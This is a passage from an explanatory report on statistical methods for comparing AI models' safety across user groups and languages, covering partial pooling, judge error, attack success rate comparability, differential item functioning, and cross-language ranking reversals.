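Some doctors think the warnings go too far. Rothwell (2005), in *Subgroup analysis in randomised controlled trials*, accepts that reversals are very rare in trials but calls this "much less reassuring than it seems". Many treatments carry no substantial risk of harm, so at worst they fail to work, which rules out a reversal. The rarity also applies to unexpected reversals, whereas doctors who understand the mechanism have often predicted reversals correctly. For example, ACE inhibitors benefit most people with high blood pressure but harm those whose condition comes from narrowed kidney arteries.

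Both points apply to language models. A comparison of two models has no placebo, and either model can be the less safe one. If the two are about equally safe on average, modest variation between user groups is enough to reverse their ranking. Reversals should therefore be more common between similar models than between a useful drug and a placebo, although many will be too small to matter or to detect.

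Patients with different star signs take the same aspirin, but Swahili and English speakers send a model different text, and developers may have trained the model on far less of one language than the other. Bi and colleagues note that a model can perform well overall but poorly in less represented languages. If two developers divided their safety training differently between languages, the ranking of their models could plausibly reverse from one language to another.

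This argument is weaker for traits that prompts don't reveal. If teenagers and adults type similar prompts and nothing indicates their age, the model has little basis for responding to them differently, and an apparent reversal between them deserves little trust. Reversals deserve even less trust when testers find the groups by searching the data. Bi and colleagues point out that a clustering algorithm divides even a uniform population into groups, and that small groups are hard to estimate and easy to find by chance.

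Rothwell considers replication the best test of a subgroup finding. Repeating a drug trial takes years, but AI testers can often try fresh prompts on the same two models within days. They can also follow his rule of naming a few important subgroups, and the expected direction of each effect, before collecting data. If testers predict from a model's training data that it will lose its lead in Swahili, testing that prediction is a single comparison and needs no correction for the other 377 pairs.

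## Can information borrowed from other groups make up for small samples?

If testers have 200 conversations with teenagers and thousands with other users, estimating the difference between models for teenagers from the teenagers' data alone gives a noisy result. Assuming that teenagers are like everyone else rules out a reversal in advance. Partial pooling is a compromise between these two approaches. It usually makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it can hide a real reversal in one small group.

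### Partial pooling

The method assumes that the true model differences vary from group to group around an overall difference D, with a standard deviation of t. The observed difference d_g in group g has a standard error of s. If both kinds of variation follow a normal distribution, the best estimate for the group is

D + w(d_g − D), where w = t²/(t² + s²)

The weight w is the share of the estimate that comes from the group's own data. It is low when the group is small, which makes s large, or when the groups are similar, which makes t small. The pooled estimate has a standard deviation of s√w, which is always less than s.

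In the worked example of the Gail–Simon test, model A's unsafe rate for teenagers was 6 points higher than model B's, with a standard error of 2.85 points. The overall difference was −1.2 points, which we can treat as known. If t is 2 points, w is 4/(4 + 8.1), or 0.33. The pooled estimate is then −1.2 + 0.33 × 7.2, or about +1.2 points, and the probability that A is less safe for teenagers is 76%. The table shows the results for other values of t.

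| Spread between groups, t | Weight on the teenagers' own data | Pooled estimate (points) | Probability that A is less safe for teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | −0.4 | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | +1.2 | 76% |
| 4 | 66% | +3.6 | 94% |
| 6 | 82% | +4.7 | 97% |
| No pooling | 100% | +6.0 | 98% |

The Gail–Simon test gave p = 0.018 for the same data, which matches the last row, where every possible difference is assumed to be equally plausible beforehand. If t is 2, a true difference of +6 would be 3.6 standard deviations from the overall difference, so most of the observed gap counts as chance in the formula.

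Pooling hardly changes the estimate for adults, who had 1,800 conversations per model. With t at 2, the estimate moves only from −2.0 to −1.9 points, and A is almost certainly safer for them. The probability of a reversal between the two groups is therefore also about 76%.

### How much do groups differ?

The conclusion depends on t, which is hard to estimate from only a few groups. If testers estimate t from the adults and teenagers alone, its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 180 points, even though two unsafe rates can't differ by more than 100 points. Depending on which value in that interval testers use, the probability that A is less safe for teenagers ranges from 58% to 98%. Adding groups narrows the interval slowly. With 22 groups, each as noisy as the teenagers, and a true t of 2 points, a typical interval would still run from 0 to about 4 points.

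A standard example in statistics has the same problem. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, reanalyse experiments on coaching for the SAT, an American college admissions test, in eight schools. The estimated effects ranged from −3 to +28 points, with standard errors of 9 to 18. The most likely value of t was zero, but the data were compatible with values up to about 10. A Bayesian analysis, which averages over the plausible values of t, pulled all eight estimates into a range from 5 to 11 points. In the two schools where coaching had appeared slightly harmful, the estimates rose from −3 and −1 to +6 and +5.

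Testers can also learn about t from a leaderboard, which contains hundreds of pairs of AI models measured in the same user groups. They can check how much the difference between two models typically varies across those groups and use that as a starting point for a new pair.

### Does pooling replace corrections for multiple comparisons?

Dixon and Simon applied this reasoning to subgroups in clinical trials in 1991. Their method, as Bayman and colleagues describe it, handles traits with two values and gives each trait an interaction term, the amount by which the treatment effect changes for patients who have that trait. The method assumes that these terms come from a normal distribution centred on zero, so it pulls their estimates towards zero. Three traits make eight kinds of patient but need only three interaction terms, so even a rare combination gets a usable estimate. The method assumes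 that reversals are unlikely, and in a later version Simon assumed that there were none.

Gelman and colleagues argue that models of this type usually make corrections for multiple comparisons unnecessary. A Bonferroni correction widens the intervals without changing the estimates, whereas partial pooling moves the estimates towards each other. When two groups have the same standard error, pooling multiplies the z-score for the comparison between them by √w. With s at 2.85 and t at 2, a comparison then needs an unpooled z-score of 3.4 to be significant, instead of 1.96. A Bonferroni correction for about 80 tests would be equally strict. But the pooling adjustment depends on how alike the groups are, so it is just as strict for one comparison as for thousands.

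Gelman and colleagues tested the argument in 1,000 simulations of the eight schools. When the true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points, 7% of the comparisons between schools were significant without pooling, and only 63% of those had the right sign. With pooling, 0.5% were significant, and 89% of those had the right sign. When the standard deviation was 10 points, pooling raised the share of significant comparisons with the right sign from 86% to 96%, but it reduced the share of comparisons that were significant from 12% to 3%. Pooling made significant results more reliable mainly by making them rarer. It can also produce more significant results than a correction for multiple comparisons does if groups differ greatly compared with the noise, as they found for the average mathematics scores of American states.

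Their reasoning suits ranking reversals in one respect. They doubt that any two groups are ever exactly equal, so they worry less about falsely claiming a difference than about getting its sign wrong, which is the error in a false reversal.

But a hierarchical model (one that treats the groups' true values as draws from a common distribution) is a poor test of whether any reversal exists. If the true differences have a mean of −1.2 and a standard deviation of 2, A is less safe in 27% of groups. With 22 groups, the probability of at least one reversal is over 99.9% before anyone collects data. The prior that Bayman and colleagues used gave a 16% probability of a reversal with two groups and 37% with seven. Such a model is more useful for estimating which groups have reversals and how large they are.

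The exemption from corrections for multiple comparisons also depends on the assumed distribution. If the true differences follow it, A is less safe in 76% of the groups given a 76% probability that A is less safe, even if the tester looks only at the most striking results. Otherwise, this is not guaranteed. Gelman and colleagues would not treat 120 combinations of outcome, treatment, sex and race as interchangeable draws from one distribution, and a leaderboard's combinations of models and user groups have at least as much structure.

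### Can pooling erase a real reversal?

Suppose A is safer by 2 points in 21 user groups and less safe by 6 points in one small group. The 22 true differences have a mean of −1.6 and a standard deviation of 1.7. If the small group has a standard error of 2.85 and testers observe exactly its true difference, pooling reduces the estimate from +6 to +0.4 and gives a 60% probability that A is less safe there. Because the other 21 groups are so similar, pooling treats most of the reversal as noise. This is a serious objection to pooling in safety evaluations, because a small group unlike the others is often the one testers most need to know about.

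One reply is to use a prior that allows for unusual groups. If 95% of groups vary around the overall difference with a t of 2 and 5% with a t of 10, this prior raises the teenagers' estimate only from +1.2 to +1.6 points. With 800 teenage conversations instead of 200 and the same observed rates, it raises the estimate from +3.6 to +4.5. A wider prior therefore helps most when the group already has a fair amount of data.

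Group-level predictors can help more, because the hierarchical model then pulls each group towards the value that its characteristics predict instead of towards a common mean. If results from other groups of young users suggest that A should be about 3 points less safe for teenagers, and t around that prediction is 2, the teenagers' pooled estimate is +4.0 points and the probability that A is less safe for them is 99%. The tester has to choose the predictor, like the user groups, before seeing the results.

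Dixon and Simon's simpler remedy was to leave a subgroup out of the pooling if it is of special interest from the start. A school that cares about teenagers would then rely on the teenagers' own data and accept the wide interval.

Sensitivity analysis can at least show how much the answer depends on the prior. For teenagers, the pooled estimate favours B whenever t is above 1.3 points, but the probability that A is less safe reaches 95% only if t is above about 4.6. A t that large would mean that the difference between the models ranged from about −10 to +8 points across most groups, which is hard to believe when their overall unsafe rates are 4.8% and 6%. On these data, a reversal is more likely than not, but a tester who considers a t of about 2 realistic should collect more conversations with teenagers before claiming one.

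### Groups defined by several traits

Combining a few traits can produce tiny groups. In a sample of 5,000 hospital patients with diabetes, 2,689 are women, 620 are women over 80 and only 6 are Hispanic women over 80. Four racial categories, four age bands and two genders make 32 groups, nearly half of which have fewer than 25 patients. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses this dataset to test a way of borrowing information between groups that share a trait.

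The method predicts an AI system's performance in each group by adding up several terms. There is a baseline, a term for each trait value (such as "Hispanic" or "aged 80 to 99"), a term for each exact combination, and terms for explanatory factors such as earlier hospital stays. There are more terms than groups, so the data alone cannot determine them. The method chooses the terms θ_j that minimise

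Σ (predicted_g − observed_g)² / s_g² + λ Σ |θ_j|

The first sum measures how badly the predictions fit, and the second penalises large terms, a technique called the lasso. If the penalty λ is zero, every group keeps its own observed value, and if λ is very large, all groups get the same value. Herlihy and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation, which means fitting the terms to nine tenths of the data, checking the predictions on the remaining tenth, and repeating this for each tenth.

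The lasso sets many terms to exactly zero. With the other terms held fixed, a group's own term stays nonzero only if the group's result differs from the prediction by more than λs_g²/2. A group with a tenth as much data therefore needs a difference ten times as large, so this method too can erase a reversal in a small group.

The AI system in the test predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Herlihy and colleagues treated 73,988 admissions as the full population, drew 20 samples of 5,000, and compared the estimates from each sample with the true values. On six performance measures, structured regression was considerably more accurate than separate estimates for each group, and the gains were largest in groups of 25 or fewer. Empirical Bayes, which applies the weight formula above with t estimated from the data, did about as well as structured regression.

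Structured regression also narrowed confidence intervals by up to 20%, and the intervals did not miss the true value more often than they should. Narrowing an interval by 20% would otherwise take about 56% more data. This gain is useful, but according to the earlier power calculations, detecting many reversals takes several times as much data.

Even with pooling, analysts still need to count independent observations correctly. Herlihy and colleagues also analysed the word error rates of five commercial speech recognition systems on 4,282 recordings from 105 speakers. When they treated the recordings as independent, they found evidence that race and gender had a combined effect beyond their separate ones (p < 0.001). When they averaged the results for each speaker, they no longer found enough evidence of this combined effect.

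### Hierarchical methods for AI evaluations

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, offer software for fitting hierarchical models to AI evaluations, including those with fewer than 20 data points each. The models work with the log-odds of an outcome, log(p/(1 − p)). For a safety comparison, testers could write the log-odds of an unsafe reply as

overall level + AI model + user group + (AI model × user group)

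If the last term, the interaction, is zero for every combination, the same AI model is safer in every group. Rankings can reverse only if some interaction terms are not zero, and partial pooling pulls these terms towards zero. A group with no unsafe replies in 50 gets an estimated rate above zero, based partly on the other groups. Testers can also add terms for prompts and repeated replies to account for clustering. HUMAINE also uses a hierarchical model to rank AI models by human preference.

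*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical modeling with three other approaches, including the cluster bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole clusters of data. On a benchmark of AI agents, the hierarchical model's estimate of how reasoning affects performance was four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's. That stability is useful when data are expensive, but an estimate for an unusual group that comes mostly from other groups' data will be stable even if it is wrong.

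Such methods can also represent levels other than user groups. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) divides agent tests into scenarios, instances of each scenario and repeated samples, in order to separate variation between runs from variation between tasks.

A stricter policy is to report nothing for very small groups. The software in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives no statistics for fewer than 15 observations. This prevents readers from mistaking a borrowed estimate for a measurement, but leaves the smallest groups out of the results. Testers could instead publish the pooled estimate with its weight w, so readers can see how little of it comes from the group itself.

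### Can language models stand in for human raters?

People from different groups may disagree about whether a reply is harmful, and raters from small groups are hard to recruit. Some researchers therefore prompt a language model to answer as a member of a small group. This also borrows information, but from the model's training data instead of other groups in the evaluation.

In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to safety on a large scale. They built Demo-SafetyBench, a set of 43,050 prompts with demographic profiles attached, and asked three language models to rate how unsafe each prompt was for its profile. GPT-4o had the highest reliability score, 0.87, and the lowest "demographic sensitivity", 0.119 (reported as 0.092 elsewhere in the paper). Naseem and colleagues conclude that such evaluation can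 be "both scalable and demographically robust".

The figures don't support that conclusion, because there were no human ratings to compare them with. The reliability score measures how consistently a model rates prompts within the same category of harm, such as violence or privacy, and a model's ratings could be perfectly consistent yet differ from those of every group it was meant to represent. Low demographic sensitivity is also ambiguous, because if real groups disagree about safety, a simulated rater whose answers barely change with the demographic profile is failing to reproduce that disagreement.

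In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 language models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had the models complete a 68-question work survey that 263 people had already answered. A score from 0 to 1 measured how well the simulated answers reproduced the statistical patterns in the human data. The best language model scored 0.81, a simple statistical model fitted to other employees' answers scored 0.82, and the real answers of the people being simulated scored 0.89.

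The language models got some group differences right. Changing a profile from non-manager to manager shifted the answers by 0.49 standard deviations on average, close to the human difference of 0.46. But the models' answers covered too little of the scale, and on four of seven tests their pooled answers showed a significant indirect effect of one attitude on another where the human data did not. Predictions of people's self-rated job performance from the simulated data were on average worse than guessing the mean.

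A larger simulated sample did not solve the problem either. On a shorter version of the score, increasing the sample from 10 to 200 respondents raised the statistical model's score from 0.69 to 0.82, but the best language model's only from 0.69 to 0.74. More simulated respondents reduce random error but not the language model's bias, so a tester who counted them as real people would get a narrow confidence interval around the wrong value.

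Work attitudes are very different from judgements of harm. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) used more relevant data in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, with 43,402 human ratings of how offensive, polite or intimate a text is. They scored from 0 to 1 how well 23 open-weight language models matched each group's distribution of ratings, with and without a demographic profile in the prompt. Without a profile, the models matched white and college-educated raters best.

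For models trained to follow instructions, adding a profile had almost no effect on average, but the effects ran in opposite directions for different groups, as can also happen beneath an aggregate safety score. The profile brought the models closer to white raters and to men, and moved them away from Black and Asian raters and from women. The match worsened most on offensiveness, falling by 0.074 for Black raters and 0.087 for Black women. A fall of 0.074 is equivalent to moving about 30% of the ratings one step further away on the five-point scale.

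The models seem to have relied on stereotypes. Black raters found the comments 0.052 more offensive than average on a scale from 0 to 1, but giving the models a Black rater's profile raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the profile "woman" raised the models' ratings by 0.039. An evaluation with these simulated raters would show a disagreement between women and the average rater that doesn't exist.

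Occhipinti and colleagues left out the safety ratings in their source data because those ratings used a different scale. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) tests simulated raters on safety, using human ratings of AI-generated images. The rank correlation between a small Gemma model's ratings and those of demographic groups was 0.024 when the model was given no demographic information and 0.23 when it was. The information helped in this case, but the agreement was still weak, and a larger model might do better.

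Simulated ratings can still supplement human ones. Testers can collect both for a sample of replies, measure the simulation's error on that sample, and use it to correct the simulated ratings of the remaining replies. If the correlation between simulated and human ratings is r, the usual linear correction reduces the number of human ratings needed by at most a fraction r², however many simulated ratings the testers generate. The reduction is therefore at most 64% if r is 0.8 and 9% if r is 0.3. Testers also have to measure r within each user group, which requires human raters from that group.

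## Can the measurement itself create or hide a reversal?

Larger samples, corrections and pooling guard against chance errors, but not against errors that go in the same direction every time. The judge may miss more of one model's unsafe replies than of the other's, or a prompt's meaning may change in translation. Either problem can make the less safe model look safer, and collecting more replies then makes the wrong result look more certain.

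### A judge with the same errors for both models

Suppose that a judge catches a share se of the truly unsafe replies (its sensitivity) and clears a share sp of the safe ones (its specificity). If a model's true unsafe rate is p, the judge correctly flags se × p of its replies and wrongly flags (1 − sp)(1 − p). The observed unsafe rate is the sum of the two:

(se + sp − 1) × p + (1 − sp)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same formula for the share of correct answers. When a tester subtracts one model's rate from another's, the constant 1 − sp cancels, which leaves

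observed difference = (se + sp − 1) × true difference

Statisticians call the multiplier Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags replies at random. If J is above zero and the judge has the same error rates for both models, the observed difference has the right sign on average.

A low J can still hide a reversal. In the running example, model A is unsafe in 12% of its replies to teenagers and model B in 6%. A judge that catches 70% of unsafe replies and clears 95% of safe ones has a J of 0.65, so it would report unsafe rates of about 12.8% and 8.9%. The gap shrinks from 6 points to 3.9, and the teenagers' half of the test needs about 1,060 conversations per model for enough power, up from 380. A judge that is good in English but this poor in Swahili would make a reversal in Swahili harder to detect. It would also shrink the gap between the models more in Swahili than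 in English, so the ordinary interaction test could find an interaction even if the true gap is the same in both languages.

### Errors that differ between models

If the judge's error rates differ between the two models, the measured difference between them can have the wrong sign. Suppose the judge never flags a safe reply, but flags only 40% of A's unsafe replies to teenagers and 90% of B's. The true unsafe-reply rates of 12% for A and 6% for B then appear as 4.8% and 5.4%. This hides the reversal, because A now looks safer for teenagers as well as for adults.

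A judge can create a reversal even if its error rates for each model are the same in every user group. Suppose the true unsafe rates are 4% for A and 8% for B in one group, and 8% for A and 10% for B in another, so A is safer in both. If the judge catches 90% of A's unsafe replies and 60% of B's in each group, the observed rates are 3.6% for A and 4.8% for B in the first group, but 7.2% for A and 6.0% for B in the second. Because the judge misses more of B's unsafe replies, A appears less safe than B in the second group, and a quantitative interaction looks qualitative.

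False alarms matter even more when failures are rare, because nearly all replies are safe. If the judge catches every unsafe reply but wrongly flags 1% of A's safe replies and 8% of B's, the teenagers' true failure rates of 12% for A and 6% for B become measured rates of 12.9% and 13.5%.

A judge can be equally accurate on two equally unsafe systems and still make one look less safe than the other. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which half of each system's replies are unsafe and the judge is right about 80% of each system's replies, but it marks 46% of the first system's replies as unsafe and 60% of the second's. Those figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's unsafe replies and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. J is 0.6 for both systems, so comparing J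 alone would not reveal the problem either.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports real data in which LLM judges reversed the ranking of two models, though on a test of knowledge rather than safety. Gemma 3 12B answered 4.8 percentage points more of the biology questions correctly than Qwen 2.5 7B. But Gemma 3 was 12.7 points behind when Mistral Large judged the answers (95% confidence interval −17.3 to −7.9), and 11.5 points behind when Gemma 4 31B did. On mathematics questions, where the two models were practically tied, both judges again gave Qwen a significant lead.

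It is hard to predict which model a judge will favour. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. But in Fiedler's biology test, a Gemma judge underrated a Gemma model.

Judges also differ in the harms they flag. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), two of the three pairs of automated safety judges had kappas of only 0.47 and 0.48 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). ShieldGemma flagged far fewer replies about cyberattacks and financial crime than the other judges, but more replies about chemical weapons. If one user group's prompts are mostly about fraud and another's are mostly about weapons, a single judge can have quite different error rates in the two groups.

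### Can testers correct for the judge?

If testers know se and sp, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

p = (observed rate + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

Lee and colleagues estimate se and sp from a calibration set, a sample of replies that people have also graded. Dividing by J magnifies errors in these estimates, so the correction is unstable when the judge is poor. The correction can also make a comparison worse if testers calibrate the judge once and apply the result to both models. In Fiedler's biology test with Mistral Large, this shared calibration moved the estimate from −12.7 points to −33. A different method, which starts from people's grades for each model and uses the judge only to reduce noise, gave +14.9 points, which had the right sign but was three times too large.

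A test for a reversal therefore needs calibration data for each model in each user group, which means four sets for two models and two groups. Random samples are inefficient because they contain few unsafe replies. At an unsafe rate of 6%, people would have to grade 200 replies to find about 12 unsafe ones. If the judge caught 9 of those 12, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from 47% to 91%, which is too wide to rule out errors like those in the examples above.

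### When are two attack success rates comparable?

Chouldechova and colleagues treat judge error as one part of a wider problem. They study the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which testers get a model to misbehave. They argue that a comparison of two such rates supports a claim about safety if the quantities behind the rates are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and the rates measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity).

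One published comparison fails the first condition because it gave a new attack 392 attempts at each request but scored an older one on a single reply. It reported success rates of 89% for the new attack and 31% for the older one. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt succeeds at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time.

The number of attempts per prompt can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose that model A has a 5% chance of giving an unsafe reply on each attempt, whatever the prompt, while model B always gives an unsafe reply to 10% of prompts and never to the rest. With one attempt per prompt, A gives unsafe replies to 5% of prompts and B to 10%. With 50 attempts, A gives at least one unsafe reply to about 92% of prompts, while B stays at 10%. The first ranking is correct for people who ask once, and the second is correct for people who keep trying. A tester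 who allowed one attempt per prompt for adults and 50 for teenagers would therefore find a reversal between the age groups that was caused by the number of attempts rather than by age.

Invalid prompts break the second condition. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a well-known jailbreak study. They judged that answering would clearly violate the developer's policy for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answers harmless questions looks unsafe on such prompts, so results for a group whose prompt set contains more of them will tend to favour whichever model refuses more.

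They advise defining the target quantity first, checking that the prompts fit it, and reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model. They say the two conditions together are sufficient for a meaningful comparison, and that the first is also necessary. When the second fails, a flawed measurement can still rank two models correctly if the true gap between them is large.

### Prompts that behave differently across groups

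Educational testers have long worried about questions that are unfair to one group of pupils. Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when a test item is harder for one group than for another at equal ability on the trait being measured. In a multilingual safety test, the item is a prompt, the test-taker is an AI model and the trait is the model's safety. Zhang and colleagues describe the log-odds of a safe reply as

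α × [model's safety in the language − (prompt's hardness + language's difficulty + prompt's extra difficulty in that language)]

where α is larger for prompts that separate safe from unsafe models more sharply. The last term is the DIF. Some of it comes from translation: a prompt about how to hot-wire a car became one about how to warm a car.

To estimate these terms, testers need anchor items, which are prompts they assume work the same way in every language. Without anchors, testers can't tell whether Swahili makes the prompts harder or the models less safe. Zhang and colleagues discarded prompts that almost always or almost never got safe replies, tested how differently each remaining prompt worked in other languages than in English, and chose the 40 most stable of the original 315 as anchors. They call this method a heuristic. If most prompts shift in the same direction, the ones that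 look stable may have shifted too.

In this formula, DIF can't reverse a ranking. Two models that answer the same prompt in the same language face the same difficulty, so the model that is safer in that language is safer on every prompt. This assumes that safety is a single trait. If it isn't, the ranking can reverse, as in this invented example. Half of a test's prompts are about weapons and half are about fraud. In English, A is unsafe on 4% of the weapons prompts and 12% of the fraud prompts, and B on 8% and 6%. B is safer overall, with an unsafe rate of 7% compared with A's 8%. A bad translation makes all the fraud prompts harmless, so neither model gives an unsafe reply to them. A's overall rate is then 2% and B's is 4%. The ranking reverses because the translated test no longer measures resistance to fraud requests.

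Zhang and colleagues' data are somewhat reassuring. They used factor analysis, which looks for underlying traits that could explain the pattern of replies. Their cut-off for treating safety as one trait was a first factor 3 times as strong as the second. The ratio was 7.4 on one dataset but only 3.3 on another.

In tests of ability, items also shift in difficulty between languages. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, analysed about 100 language models' answers to two translated benchmarks, using the quarter of questions with the most stable difficulty as anchors. They traced the differences between languages to particular items. On the mathematics benchmark MGSM, some questions kept nearly the same place in the order of difficulty in all 11 languages, while others moved across almost the whole range. The order was fairly similar in German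 and Russian (a rank correlation of 0.72), but much less so in French and Telugu (0.19).

### Rebuilding the test for near-tied models

Zheng and Yang (September 2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, measured how far the choice of items can change a ranking. They looked for DIF between families of models, such as Llama and Qwen, on five ability benchmarks. Using models from half of the owners, they selected the half of the items with the least DIF and reweighted them to preserve the mix of subjects and difficulty. They then ranked the other owners' models on the rebuilt benchmark, and repeated the process with the two groups of owners swapped.

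Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all comparisons between models from different families reversed. Reversals were much more common among near ties, which Zheng and Yang defined as pairs of models that scored within one percentage point of each other on the full benchmark. The table compares the rebuilt benchmarks with random selections of the same size and mix.

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random items (median) |
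|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On four benchmarks, removing high-DIF items reversed far more near ties than removing items at random did. On WinoGrande, it made no difference. No model family gained consistently, and near ties within a single family also reversed more often than expected, so differences between families explain only part of the effect. Zheng and Yang do not regard the rebuilt benchmarks as better tests.

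These reversals are between two versions of a test and don't involve user groups. They matter for user groups because testers often write separate prompts for each group. If two nearly tied models swap places between prompts for teenagers and prompts for adults, the choice of prompts alone could be responsible.

### Swapping the judges of harm benchmarks

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) ran a similar check on safety tests. They took five benchmarks based on AI companies' usage policies and separated each one's prompts from its scorer (the judge model, its instructions and the threshold for "unsafe"). They then tried all 25 combinations of prompts and scorer on 13 open models. Each model answered each prompt once, and every scorer graded the same replies.

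On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, the benchmark's own scorer labeled 97% of replies unsafe, while JailbreakBench's scorer labeled about 12% of the same replies unsafe. The first counts almost any answer as unsafe, and the second requires specific harmful detail. Changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points against 9.9), although Khan and Hadfield-Menell consider this comparison only suggestive with 13 models.

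The rankings exclude the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it barely distinguished between the models. Across the remaining 20 combinations, Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two models with their refusal training removed were always among the four least safe. The middle of the ranking was unstable. A model fine-tuned for finance ranged over nine places, and a medical model and another finance model each ranged over six. Some of that movement is probably chance, because a range depends only on a model's highest and lowest places across the 20 rankings.

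Agreement also depended on the type of harm. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.84 for fraud, but 0.39 for hate and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. As in Zheng and Yang's study, the instrument changed while the users stayed the same. A tester who used one benchmark for children and another for adults would be changing both, and on a topic such as privacy could easily mistake a disagreement between benchmarks for a difference between users.

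### Whose judgement of "unsafe" counts?

Judge error is only defined relative to a correct answer, and people often disagree about what that is. The best-known evidence comes from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), which collected safety ratings of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. *DICES Dataset* recruited 123 Americans of different ages and ethnic groups to rate every conversation, and dropped 19 of them for careless work. The majority of raters disagreed with a safety expert's label on 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in 4% the expert said safe and the majority said unsafe.

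*Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared language models with 112 DICES raters. GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.59 with the raters' average, compared with 0.51 for the median individual rater and 0.72 for the average of three random raters. These models are long out of date, but the pattern of disagreement is still useful. GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that most raters considered unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot had given bland advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal question. It flagged 21 that most raters considered safe, and 15 of those involved a biased statement or a failure to object to a hateful one. If one chatbot tended to give such advice and another tended to leave prejudice unchallenged, GPT-4 and the raters could rank the two in opposite orders.

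Groups of raters could do the same. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) inferred the rules that demographic groups seemed to use, and found that the rules specific to one group applied mostly where groups disagreed. In *PluriHarms* (2026), ethnicity, sexual orientation and political affiliation each had a small effect on how much weight people gave to harm to children.

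It is harder to show that a judge sides with a particular group. Movva and colleagues found no significant difference in how well GPT-4 matched ten groups defined by race and gender, but their data could not rule one out. For example, random sets of raters, each as large as the group of Latina women, had correlations with GPT-4 ranging from 0.44 to 0.64. Agreement with GPT-4 often varied as much within a group as across all the raters. GPT-4 also could not predict which of two ethnic groups would find a conversation more unsafe.

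Whether a reversal between rater groups is real depends on what "unsafe" means. If it means a breach of the developer's policy, the same standard applies to everyone, and a group whose ratings depart from it is making errors. If it means harm to the members of a group, their own judgement is evidence about that harm, and the ranking of two models can reverse between groups even when both groups rate the same replies. The question raters are asked has to match the definition. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, found that most people rated the harm to themselves lower than the harm to others, and that the size of the gap varied between demographic groups.

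Testers can separate the two explanations by having raters from both groups grade the replies given to both groups. If the ranking depends on which group received the replies, regardless of who grades them, the models respond differently to the two groups. If it depends only on which group does the grading, the models are behaving consistently and the groups have different standards.

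## Do models trade places in safety tests across languages and user profiles?

Two AI models can swap safety rankings when the prompt language changes. In the strongest example here, which compares two open models, Llama 3.3 70B is less safe than Olmo 3.1 32B on English prompts but safer on translated ones. The evidence on user profiles is more limited. In a test of three leading models, all scored worse for vulnerable users, but their order stayed the same.

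### Models that are least safe in English

Zhang and colleagues ran the most detailed study of languages. They tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, most of them at four levels of randomness, for a total of 61 configurations. They collected about 1.9 million replies to 315 harmful requests in ten languages. Of the 61 configurations, 22 had their highest unsafe rate in English, although earlier work had found that models become less safe outside English, especially in languages with little training data.

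The 22 configurations consist of all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude, so they represent far fewer than 22 models. When each model is counted only once, using one configuration, English was the least safe language for 6 of 16 models. If every language were equally likely to come last, the expected number would be between one and two.

Most of the Grok family's gap between English and Bengali (22.0% and 12.3% unsafe) comes from the eight configurations that answer without reasoning first (35.4% and 18.8%). The eight that reason first have lower rates and a smaller gap (10.0% and 6.8%). Each family-wide percentage is based on 50,400 replies but only 315 requests. In the worst case, all the Grok configurations would fail on the same requests within each language, but those requests would differ between the two languages. Even then, the standard error of the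 gap would be about 3.3 points, a third of the gap.

The researchers repeated the test on part of another dataset, XSafety, with one reply to each of 3,080 prompts. Six of its ten languages were new. English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but eight Grok configurations had dropped out of that group and eight GPT ones had joined it. The finding that some models are least safe in English was therefore more consistent across the two tests than the list of those models.

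### Could the English result be an error?

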